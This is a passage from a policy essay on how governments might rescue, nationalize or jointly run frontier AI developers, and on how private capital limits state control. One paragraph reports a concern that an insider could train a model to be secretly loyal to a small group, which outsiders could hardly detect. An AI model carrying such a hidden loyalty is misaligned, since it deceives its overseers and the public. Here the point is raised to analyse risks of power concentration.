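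The rescue of General Motors began with emergency loans in December 2008. By the end of March 2009 the Obama administration had rejected the company's recovery plan and made its chief executive resign. The government took about 61 percent of the new company that came out of bankruptcy in July. President Obama said he had no interest in running GM, and officials mostly left daily decisions to its managers. But Congress gave a right to arbitration to car dealers that GM wanted to drop. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of about $11 billion. Britain, which rescued the bank RBS in 2008, took until 2025 to sell its last shares.

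A failing developer would have little power to refuse the government's terms for a rescue. Anthropic could reject the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause in 2026 because it had other customers and investors. A company that needed federal money to pay its staff would probably have to sign. The government could also demand a say over releases or a copy of the model files. It would choose these terms within a few days, while focused mostly on the financial damage.

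The state might also end up owning the wrong assets. If it rescued an insurer or a data centre company, it would have chips, buildings and unpaid leases, but no rights over the models or the people who make them. It would have some power, like a landlord's, over any developers that needed the space.

None of this is certain to follow from a crash. A developer can fail more slowly than a bank because it has no depositors who can all withdraw their money at once. A richer company might buy it, or a bankruptcy court could keep it running while creditors negotiated. Governments also have less money to spare than in 2008. BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) warns that high public debt leaves many of them with less room to respond to a crisis. They might therefore offer guarantees instead of cash, and take on the risk without getting any control at first.

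A government could reduce the danger of improvising a rescue by settling the terms beforehand. Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to file plans for their own orderly failure. A similar plan for an AI developer could set out who would guard the model files, who would maintain the developer's safeguards, and whether creditors could sell the models abroad. Congress could also decide in advance which voting rights the state would take in a rescue and when it would have to sell its shares.

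## Full nationalization and a single state project

A state could also take over an AI developer deliberately, by buying it, passing a law, or banning private training at the frontier and running its own project. No democratic government has done this, but officials and executives now discuss it openly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", according to the Cairo Review. In March 2026 Sam Altman said a government project might be a better way to build AGI, though he thought it unlikely on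 current trends (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

### Four routes to a takeover

A negotiated purchase is the least hostile way to nationalize a company. France bought out the power company EDF this way in 2023, paying about €9.7 billion for the 16 percent it did not already own. AI developers are harder to buy because a government that bought every ordinary share in OpenAI and Anthropic would still need OpenAI's non-profit foundation and Anthropic's founders to give up their control.

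A statute can transfer the shares or assets whether or not the owners agree, with compensation set by a formula or a court.

Buying a developer after it has failed costs much less. When Britain took over the bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, and he concluded that the shares were worth nothing.

The government could also leave the companies in private ownership but forbid them to train models above a certain size while a state project continued. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act might have a similar effect without a formal ban if government orders took all the computing power that private developers need. She adds that lawyers dispute this, especially if neither Congress nor the courts had approved it.

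### What US law allows

A president probably cannot nationalize a developer without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had declined to grant such a power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president's power is strongest with Congress's approval and weakest against its wishes. Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953, so an order to seize OpenAI would have a weak legal basis.

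Congress could nationalize AI developers by law, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation". Courts usually set this at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and the government's urgent need for the property does not raise it. Taking only the model weights would still require compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the clause.

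The government might be able to ban private frontier training without compensating the companies. In 1942 officials closed most American gold mines so that the miners would produce metals the war effort needed. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. But in 1951 the court had ordered compensation for a coal mine that the government seized and ran to avert a strike. A ban therefore looks fairly safe from compensation claims as long as the state project does not use the companies' own weights and data centres.

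Senator Sanders's plan for a 50 percent public stake avoids compensation by calling the transfer a tax. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* described the plan as a mandated transfer of equity. A court might decide that a levy payable in shares and aimed at a few companies is a taking rather than a tax. No close precedent exists at that scale.

### Railways, atomic energy and contractor-run laboratories

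President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. The companies kept their property, and the government paid them a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over the previous three years. It ran the railways as one system, lost more than $1 billion, and returned them in March 1920. Renting a developer would be much cheaper than buying it, but a formula based on past profits would pay nothing to OpenAI's owners, who would surely challenge it. The railways also got their track back in roughly the form they had lent it, whereas the models an AI developer handed over would be almost worthless after two years of state control.

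The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of nearly all fissile material and the plants that made it, and imposed secrecy on nuclear research. Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence in 1954, and let them own the fuel in 1964. The 1946 act shows what a state monopoly on a dangerous technology might include, but it is a poor guide to creating one in AI, because the government had built the atomic industry itself and had few private owners to compensate, while AI companies have private owners, large debts and hundreds of millions of users.

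At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site and sets the mission, and a university or company hires the staff and runs the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943, and an AT&T subsidiary ran the Sandia weapons laboratory for 44 years without charging a fee. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way. This arrangement seems the best precedent for AI. The government could own a secure data centre and the models trained there, and hire OpenAI or Anthropic to do the training. The researchers would not become civil servants, and the government would not have to buy the whole company. The government would depend heavily on a contractor that understood the work better than officials did, but it already does so under its existing AI contracts.

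### What two developers would cost

The table uses OpenAI's November 2026 valuation and the roughly $1.5 trillion at which some investors value Anthropic, and it assumes federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. Buyers of whole companies often pay a premium of around 30 percent, but a compulsory purchase at market value would not require one.

| | Cost | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
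| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 21% |
| Both | $2.75 trillion | 39% |
| Both, with a 30 percent premium | $3.6 trillion | 51% |

The government could spread the cost over many years by paying the owners in bonds, as Britain did for its coal mines and railways in the 1940s. At 4.5 percent interest, bonds worth $2.75 trillion would cost about $124 billion a year.

The state would also have to pay the running costs. Judging by its revenue and operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was spending around $84 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the Manhattan and Apollo projects at 0.4 percent of US output in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year today. OpenAI alone therefore costs nearly as much to run as either project did, relative to the economy. If the state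 withdrew the models from sale for security reasons, it would lose the revenue that covers almost half of OpenAI's spending, though it would also free up the chips that serve customers. It would probably also take on Anthropic's $417 billion of future leases.

The price could also change substantially while Congress debated the purchase. OpenAI's valuation in March was $852 billion, according to Nairametrics, and waiting until November would have cost the government about $400 billion.

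Even spending $2.75 trillion would not create a single project, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would still be competing, and each belongs to a larger business that would be hard to break up. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concludes that nationalization is very unlikely, partly because the government would have to either pay trillions or expropriate the owners, which would provoke strong legal and political opposition.

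### The arguments for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument is mostly a prediction that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

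One reason for a single state project is the race between companies. A developer that delays a model for three months of safety work may lose customers to one that does not. A single project with a clear lead could accept the delay, but whether it would depends on who can order it to. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the people who estimate the risks would be separate from those who manage them. She also suggests an alert system like the one US intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These ideas are sensible, but a licensing law could also impose most of them on private developers.

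Another reason for nationalization is the risk of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Belfield writes that in 2024 no company met even the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. The third level should stop criminal groups and insiders, but stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth, which can require intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. A company that adopted such measures alone would lose staff to less strict rivals, so the government probably has to impose them on every developer. It can do that without owning the companies. State ownership also doesn't guarantee security, since Soviet spies stole atomic bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project.

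In his argument from democratic authority, Aschenbrenner says that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that no democracy would let a company's chief executive command nuclear weapons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The comparison works for a system that could decide a war, but much less well for the models most people use today, which mainly write code and answer questions.

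Schneier and Sanders's case for nationalization does not rely on superintelligence, and they call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful". They would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandoned them, which would be far cheaper than buying healthy companies. Public laboratories would take over the research, and the data centres would become regulated utilities with local or regional owners. But they expect the companies to fail because the best models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are only months behind. If they are right, the government could run a free model instead of paying for the companies. The companies' research teams would be harder to replace, and Schneier and Sanders would put them on civil-service pay, which seems likely to make researchers leave. Investors had not abandoned either company by December 2026.

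### The arguments against

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson is the most careful reply to Aschenbrenner. Their best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad", although they stress how uncertain they are.

Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly about concentrated power. With several developers, rivals have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and each must sell good models to keep its customers. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would be close to the president. They fear that someone inside could train a model to be secretly loyal to a small group, with few outsiders able to detect it. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and a law could bar it from lobbying or buying advertisements. But a government could later drop those rules, whereas a private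 developer cannot end competition just by deciding to.

Aschenbrenner answers that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries, and that nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, which need many people to build, guard and launch them. But Forethought seems to have the better argument about advanced AI, which could do the work of the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse illegal orders. The old restraints may therefore weaken just when the project becomes powerful.

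A takeover could also drive out researchers, and Congress could not make them stay, because the US Constitution bans forced labour. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), the former AI lab employee jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The engineers comply but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and whole teams have to reorganise. Investors start to price in political risk, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

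The scenario is invented, and some later events do not fit it. Anthropic's valuation rose after its fight with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon only excluded the company, and nobody had to build a product they objected to. Researchers do have bargaining power, because the best-known ones are already rich and California law lets them join a competitor at once. A ban on private frontier training would remove the option of joining a US competitor, but researchers could still move abroad or retire.

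Competition also protects against bad technical bets. OpenAI invested early in models that reason step by step, and other developers could see the results and follow. A single project could miss an idea like that, with no outside developer to show that it works. The project could run rival teams internally, as Hadshar and Davidson note, but some of the racing would then return.

China's reaction might cancel the benefit of moving faster. Suppose the United States is 12 months from some important capability and China is 19 months away, a lead of seven months. If pooling all its chips cuts the American time by a quarter, to nine months, the lead grows to ten. If China centralizes in response and also cuts its time by a quarter, it needs 14.25 months and the lead shrinks to 5.25 months. Both countries would also reach the capability with less time for safety research. China might put more effort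 into stealing the weights too, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan.

The essay *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* examines which step in AI development China would find hard to copy. Scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work, has been fairly cheap to build, so it is unlikely to be that step. If the hard step is making the chips and building enormous clusters, which export controls already target, the government has less need to own the developers.

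### How much depends on timing

Aschenbrenner's case relies heavily on the assumption that AI capable of settling a war or letting its owner dominate other states will arrive within a few years. If it does, a regulator may be too slow, and a lead of a few months could matter enormously. If it is 15 years away, the government would be giving up years of competition to prepare for an emergency that regulation might have handled. He predicted that the project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

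Short timelines also make any disruption from the takeover itself more serious. If a merger disrupts research for a year, the delay is tolerable over a decade but uses half the time available if decisive AI is two years away. Aschenbrenner recognises this and wants the government to start early, which means acting before the evidence is clear.

The need to protect weights depends least on these forecasts, because today's models can already help attackers find weaknesses in computer systems. The danger of concentrated power grows with the models' abilities, so evidence that decisive AI was near would strengthen both Aschenbrenner's case for government control and Forethought's case against a single project.

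The threat of resignations may fade. jhallard expects developers to be easier for the government to control once AI does most of the research, because 15 executives are easier to pressure than 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government could wait for that, but it would take over when the models were more powerful and the staff were least able to resist abuse.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could make Washington act sooner: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a model, or a Chinese breakthrough. All four could happen well before anyone agrees that decisive AI has arrived.

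### Allied and multinational projects

Sharing a project between countries would limit what any one government could do with it. The main proposals differ most in how much power they leave to the United States.

| | Allied partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" | Bridge-power project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US, its allies and companies | The US and eight other founders; others may join | Middle powers, without the US or China |
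| Owners | Governments and companies | Shareholders, with 52% for the US | Members, who share costs and licences |
| Who decides | The US, after consulting the others | Votes in proportion to shares | Appointed leaders under members' oversight; no voting rule yet |
| Host | The US | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | A few core sites |
| Other frontier training | Merged in later | Needs the project's approval | Continues |

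Belfield models his allied partnership on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin while allies shared the cost. The partnership would begin with a pilot model. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, and the remaining private projects would join. Allies would have little formal power, but they could threaten to leave, and the Netherlands and Taiwan control machines and factories that the project needs. Belfield rates this design above private and national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Allies have some reason for caution, because Britain and Canada contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project and the United States shut them out after the war.

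Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty that adapts the rules of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network. Eight of the founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15 percent of the project between them. Countries that follow the rules would get 10 percent, and later members and companies could buy another 23 percent. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without approval, a limit only twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

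The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes. It and the other founders would together hold 67 percent, just enough. But companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the American share of the votes would rise to about 68 percent, enough to make major decisions alone. The plan's summary would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out. The plan's author has also grown less sure of the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

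*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to compete alone. It projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. The shortage of chips is a bigger problem. In its October 2025 data, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint relies on five European gigafactories opening by 2027, but none is likely to open that soon.

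It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people from those countries who now work in California, many of whom may not want to leave. A bridge-power project seems more likely to produce a good model that its members can rely on than to take the lead.

Negotiations could be slow, so Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours an interim agreement, with permanent rules to follow. Intelsat, for example, started under interim rules in 1964, launched its first satellite the next year, and got its permanent agreement only in 1973. Because the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, the paper also recommends giving outside countries large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. Its draft treaty would let the permanent rules wait until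 five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might have a majority of the votes and the most powerful technology in the world, and little reason to accept a smaller share.

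## How private capital limits the state

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost the US government more than a third of its annual spending. Another obstacle to state control is that private companies make most of the investment in AI, and governments depend on them to keep investing.

### Public and private spending

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their plans reached as much as $745 billion in July and fell to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Not all of this is for AI; about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending, for example, was outside its cloud business.

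Public programmes are far smaller than the spending of the four American companies, which together spend about $2 billion a day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026) puts US federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) lists a $138 billion Chinese fund announced in 2025, but that fund is supposed to run for 20 years, also covers other technologies, and relies on private investors for part of its money.

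| Public programme | Size | Time the four companies need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| China's 20-year technology fund | $138 billion | 10 weeks |
| Phase III of China's chip fund | about $49 billion | 25 days |
| US federal AI contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | 10 days |
| AI share of South Korea's National Growth Fund | about $20 billion | 10 days |
| Public money for the EU's gigafactories | up to €10 billion | 6 days |
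| IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion | 14 hours |

State Grid's five-year investment plan, at up to $570 billion or so, would come closer, but little of it is specifically for AI.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* notes that China's state guidance funds complicate the comparison. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in a single funding round, some of it from the state. That is more than all private AI investment in China in 2025.

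The US federal government spends nearly ten times as much each year as the four companies plan to invest, and it can tax them, so their money alone does not make them stronger than the government. The size of the investment matters mainly because officials fear what would happen if it stopped.

### Growth and tax revenue

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how the fear of losing investment limits governments. Officials in a market economy cannot order companies to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Officials who expect this don't propose the rule, even if nobody lobbies or threatens them.

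The four companies' planned spending equals roughly 2 percent of US economic output, although some of it goes abroad and some goes to imported chips. If the companies suddenly stopped spending, the drop would be large enough to hurt a president politically.

The boom does much less for tax revenue at first, because companies can deduct the full price of a chip immediately. If 65 percent of the four companies' spending went to equipment in the United States, those deductions could cut their 2026 taxes by about $100 billion.

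Lindblom's argument is hard to test because it is mostly about rules that nobody proposes. Trump's refusal to regulate AI fits the argument, but he also dislikes regulation in many other industries. Local politics fits it badly. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and two thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

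A city whose rules drove away a data centre would lose much less than a country whose rules pushed the same investment abroad. A finished data centre employs few people, and the city may still get some of the benefits if the company builds it in the next county.

### The threat to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain. He later applied the idea to states, recalling Montesquieu's hope that movable wealth would restrain rulers because its owners could send it abroad.

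AI companies have found it hard to make a convincing threat to leave a market. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up a market of about 450 million people. A threat to delay one product is more believable, and in 2024 Meta held back a new model from Europe because of uncertainty about the rules.

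A small company can move abroad more easily. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it raised money from Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment firm. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). On December 29, Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

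Manus had moved to Singapore without Chinese regulators' approval. Chinese technology companies do this often enough that the practice is called "Singapore-washing", according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026). On April 27, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the government had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. China rarely reverses a completed takeover, but officials quoted in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, said they were applying ordinary investment law.

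Meta complied, and the companies separated their operations in May. Manus announced on September 1 that it was independent again. The founders and three earlier investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, bought the shares back from Meta at the same $2 billion valuation. Tencent took the stake that had belonged to Benchmark and became the largest outside shareholder. Regulators refused to let new investors join the buyback because they wanted Manus returned to its original state, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* reports that Manus then raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

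Moving to Singapore did not put Manus out of Beijing's reach. Beijing owned no controlling stake, but both Manus and Meta had something to lose in China. Manus had Chinese founders and investors, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad.

Beijing only partly succeeded. Benchmark left with several times its original investment. Meta could return the shares and delete data, but its engineers would still know whatever they had learned during the months the two companies worked together. Other Chinese founders may also decide to start abroad instead of moving later, which would leave Beijing with less to block.

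American frontier developers would find it even harder to move abroad, because they need huge numbers of chips and US export rules apply to those chips worldwide. Their researchers can leave more easily than the companies can.

### What officials do not know

Companies also limit the state because they understand the technology better than officials do. The number of witnesses at legislative hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share nearly tripled to 37 percent, the largest of any group, while academia's share fell to 15 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Under the voluntary White House Accord, the companies plan to write the standards their auditors will use.

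But this knowledge did not protect Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Officials need little expertise to stop a model, but far more to tell a developer how to build one or to judge whether a requested change is really impossible. This gap in expertise therefore limits the state more when it wants to direct AI research than when it only wants to forbid a release.

Governments can narrow the gap by hiring experts and testing models themselves, as the United States and Britain already do. They have to keep funding this work, though, because what their experts know about one model may not apply to the next.

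### Political spending in the 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

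| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, by early November | 41 | 10 |

The 41 wins are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

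The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The networks spent more than $21 million on his Democratic primary. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future $8 million opposing him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, so it is hard to argue that money decided the race. His defeat may still frighten other legislators.

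The victory also hurt Leading the Future, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In the general election, the network spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes this as the industry's largest bet of the autumn. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

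The industry could easily spend more. The two networks' combined $117 million equals about an hour and a half of the four large companies' capital spending. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, though he has many interests besides AI.

Money probably does more to stop a law than to pass one, because opponents of a federal bill have to win only once, in the House, the Senate or the White House. But AI money now supports both sides, so it blocks regulation less reliably than it would if the whole industry agreed.

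### Control that shareholders cannot buy

Some AI companies have also arranged their shares so that no outside investor, including a government, can take control by buying them. Suppose a company's founders hold 14 percent of its shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. A state that bought all the remaining shares would own 86 percent of the company but have only 38 percent of the votes.

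Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in roughly this way, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Google's parent company, Alphabet. Other arrangements have a similar effect at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no controlling shareholder.

These structures do not protect a company from laws or export licensing. They may even help a government that prefers to apply pressure privately, because it has to persuade only one or two people. But they also let founders refuse government demands. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 without having to worry that shareholders would replace its board. Intel's directors, who had no controlling shareholder to protect them, accepted the government's terms. Intel also needed the money, so structure explains only part of the difference in outcome.

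### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power can shift from a foreign investor to the state. Before a mining company digs a mine abroad, it can demand low taxes, because the host country needs the investment and the company can go elsewhere. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, and the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile, for instance, raised taxes on its American-owned copper mines, bought majority stakes in the late 1960s, and nationalized them in 1971.

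Data centres look exposed to the same treatment. Suppose one costs $4 billion, $3 billion of it for equipment, and customers pay $1.5 billion a year to use it. The owner spends $200 million a year to run it and needs another $980 million a year to cover the investment, based on the yearly costs used earlier of 30 cents per dollar spent on chips and 8 cents per dollar spent on a long-lived building.

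| Situation | Highest yearly tax the owner would accept |
|---|---|
| Before building | $320 million |
| After building, if the chips cannot leave | $1.3 billion |
| After building, if the chips can move at no cost | $400 million |

If the chips cannot be moved, the owner will keep the centre open as long as customers pay more than the tax and the running costs. If the owner could earn just as much from the chips in another country, the government can take only $80 million a year more than it could have before construction. In practice, moving chips is slow and expensive, and the government could forbid it, so the amount it can take lies between these two cases.

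The state's advantage also fades quickly. Fitzgerald reports that Google told investors its servers and networking equipment, about 65 percent of its recent technical investment, generally last six years, while its data centres last between 7 and 40. A country that seized a copper mine could sell copper for decades, but one that imposed harsh terms on a data centre would need new chips within a few years and might find that nobody would supply them.

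In a 1987 study of American manufacturers in developing countries, Stephen Kobrin found little sign that host governments gained an advantage over the companies with time in industries where the technology kept changing.

Companies may lose some bargaining power even before they build, because once they have promised to pay for chips and buildings, they badly need the permits and power connections to use them. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of obligations that were mostly leases yet to begin.

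### Which AI assets can move

A state has the most leverage over things that cannot leave and that a company cannot easily replace.

| Asset | How easily it moves | Who has leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Within minutes | The developer's home state, until a copy leaves |
| Researchers | Fairly easily | States that control visas and passports |
| Company registration | Easily on paper | States where founders, investors or customers remain |
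| Chips | By air freight, if the law allows | The host, and states that license new supplies |
| Data centre buildings | Not at all | The host |
| Grid connections | Not at all | The local utility and its regulator |
| Chip factories | Not at all, and slow to copy | The host and its equipment suppliers |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in under 15 minutes. A state that wants to control weights therefore has to act before they leave the country, through security rules or export law, whereas it can wait longer to act on a data centre.

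The United States is in the strongest position because it has most of the frontier researchers, many of the data centres, and power over chip supplies. China has less power over chips but can exert authority over founders, as Meta's experience showed. Taiwan and the Netherlands have great leverage over hardware but very little over what developers do with it. A country that hosts only data centres can bargain over electricity prices, taxes and a share of the computing time, but would struggle to bargain over model design.

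### Lessons from oil concessions

Middle Eastern governments eventually won ownership of the oil that foreign companies had controlled under concessions, but Yew and colleagues argue that this did not give them full control. Local staff had mostly learned to run the foreign suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Even where new contracts in the 1970s favoured the producing countries, their governments often could not examine what the companies were doing.

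After Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, British technicians left, a boycott kept Iranian oil off the world market, and exports nearly stopped until after the coup of 1953.

Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in "sovereign AI" projects. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and its software licences start at $4,500 per chip per year, which would be $36 million a year for a centre with 8,000 chips. A country whose engineers know only one supplier's tools will find it harder to switch to another. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much local people can build and modify for themselves, much as Aramco now scores its suppliers on training and research inside Saudi Arabia.

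Cloud companies can also cut off a government. In 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services.

The comparison with oil fails mainly because oil exists only in certain places. A company that wanted Iranian oil had to deal with Iran, but one that wants a data centre can choose among dozens of countries with land and power. Oil producers gained strength in 1973 by coordinating their output. Countries hosting data centres would find it much harder to act together, because new hosts could undercut them.

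The closest match to an oil state may be Taiwan, though its chip factories depend on foreign machines and on engineers who could leave.

### When capital becomes scarce

By late 2026 private money was less plentiful. The four large technology companies spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment in nine months, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in that period, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

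The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, and Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion by selling securities, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to invest $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations will bring in, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports.

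The change also affected OpenAI. Besides cutting the target for its autumn funding round, it settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had wanted, according to Nairametrics. It also delayed its stock market listing and asked banks to find wealthy individuals and small investors.

A developer in that position has more reason to accept conditions from anyone who can supply money, including a government that offers contracts, cheap computing or a loan guarantee. It also has less money for political campaigns and would be hurt more by losing a large market. Gulf funds give it an alternative, but Washington can influence them through chip licences.

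Scarce capital can weaken the government as well. A new safety rule is unlikely to stop a boom when companies have more money than they can spend. But if investors are already nervous, companies can blame the rule for a collapse that might have happened anyway, and officials may fear having to organise a rescue. Lindblom's mechanism is therefore probably strongest when individual developers are weakest. A government could then find it easier to win concessions from one company than to pass a law covering all of them.

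OpenAI was still far from desperate for money in November, as its valuation had risen 47 percent since March. Financial pressure also varied between companies. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. A government that gained influence over OpenAI because the company was short of money would have gained very little influence over Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI.

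## National models compared

Researchers who compare economies have long sorted countries by how companies, investors and the state deal with one another. These categories lead to some predictions about AI policy, but several governments have acted differently.

### Three ways of sorting economies

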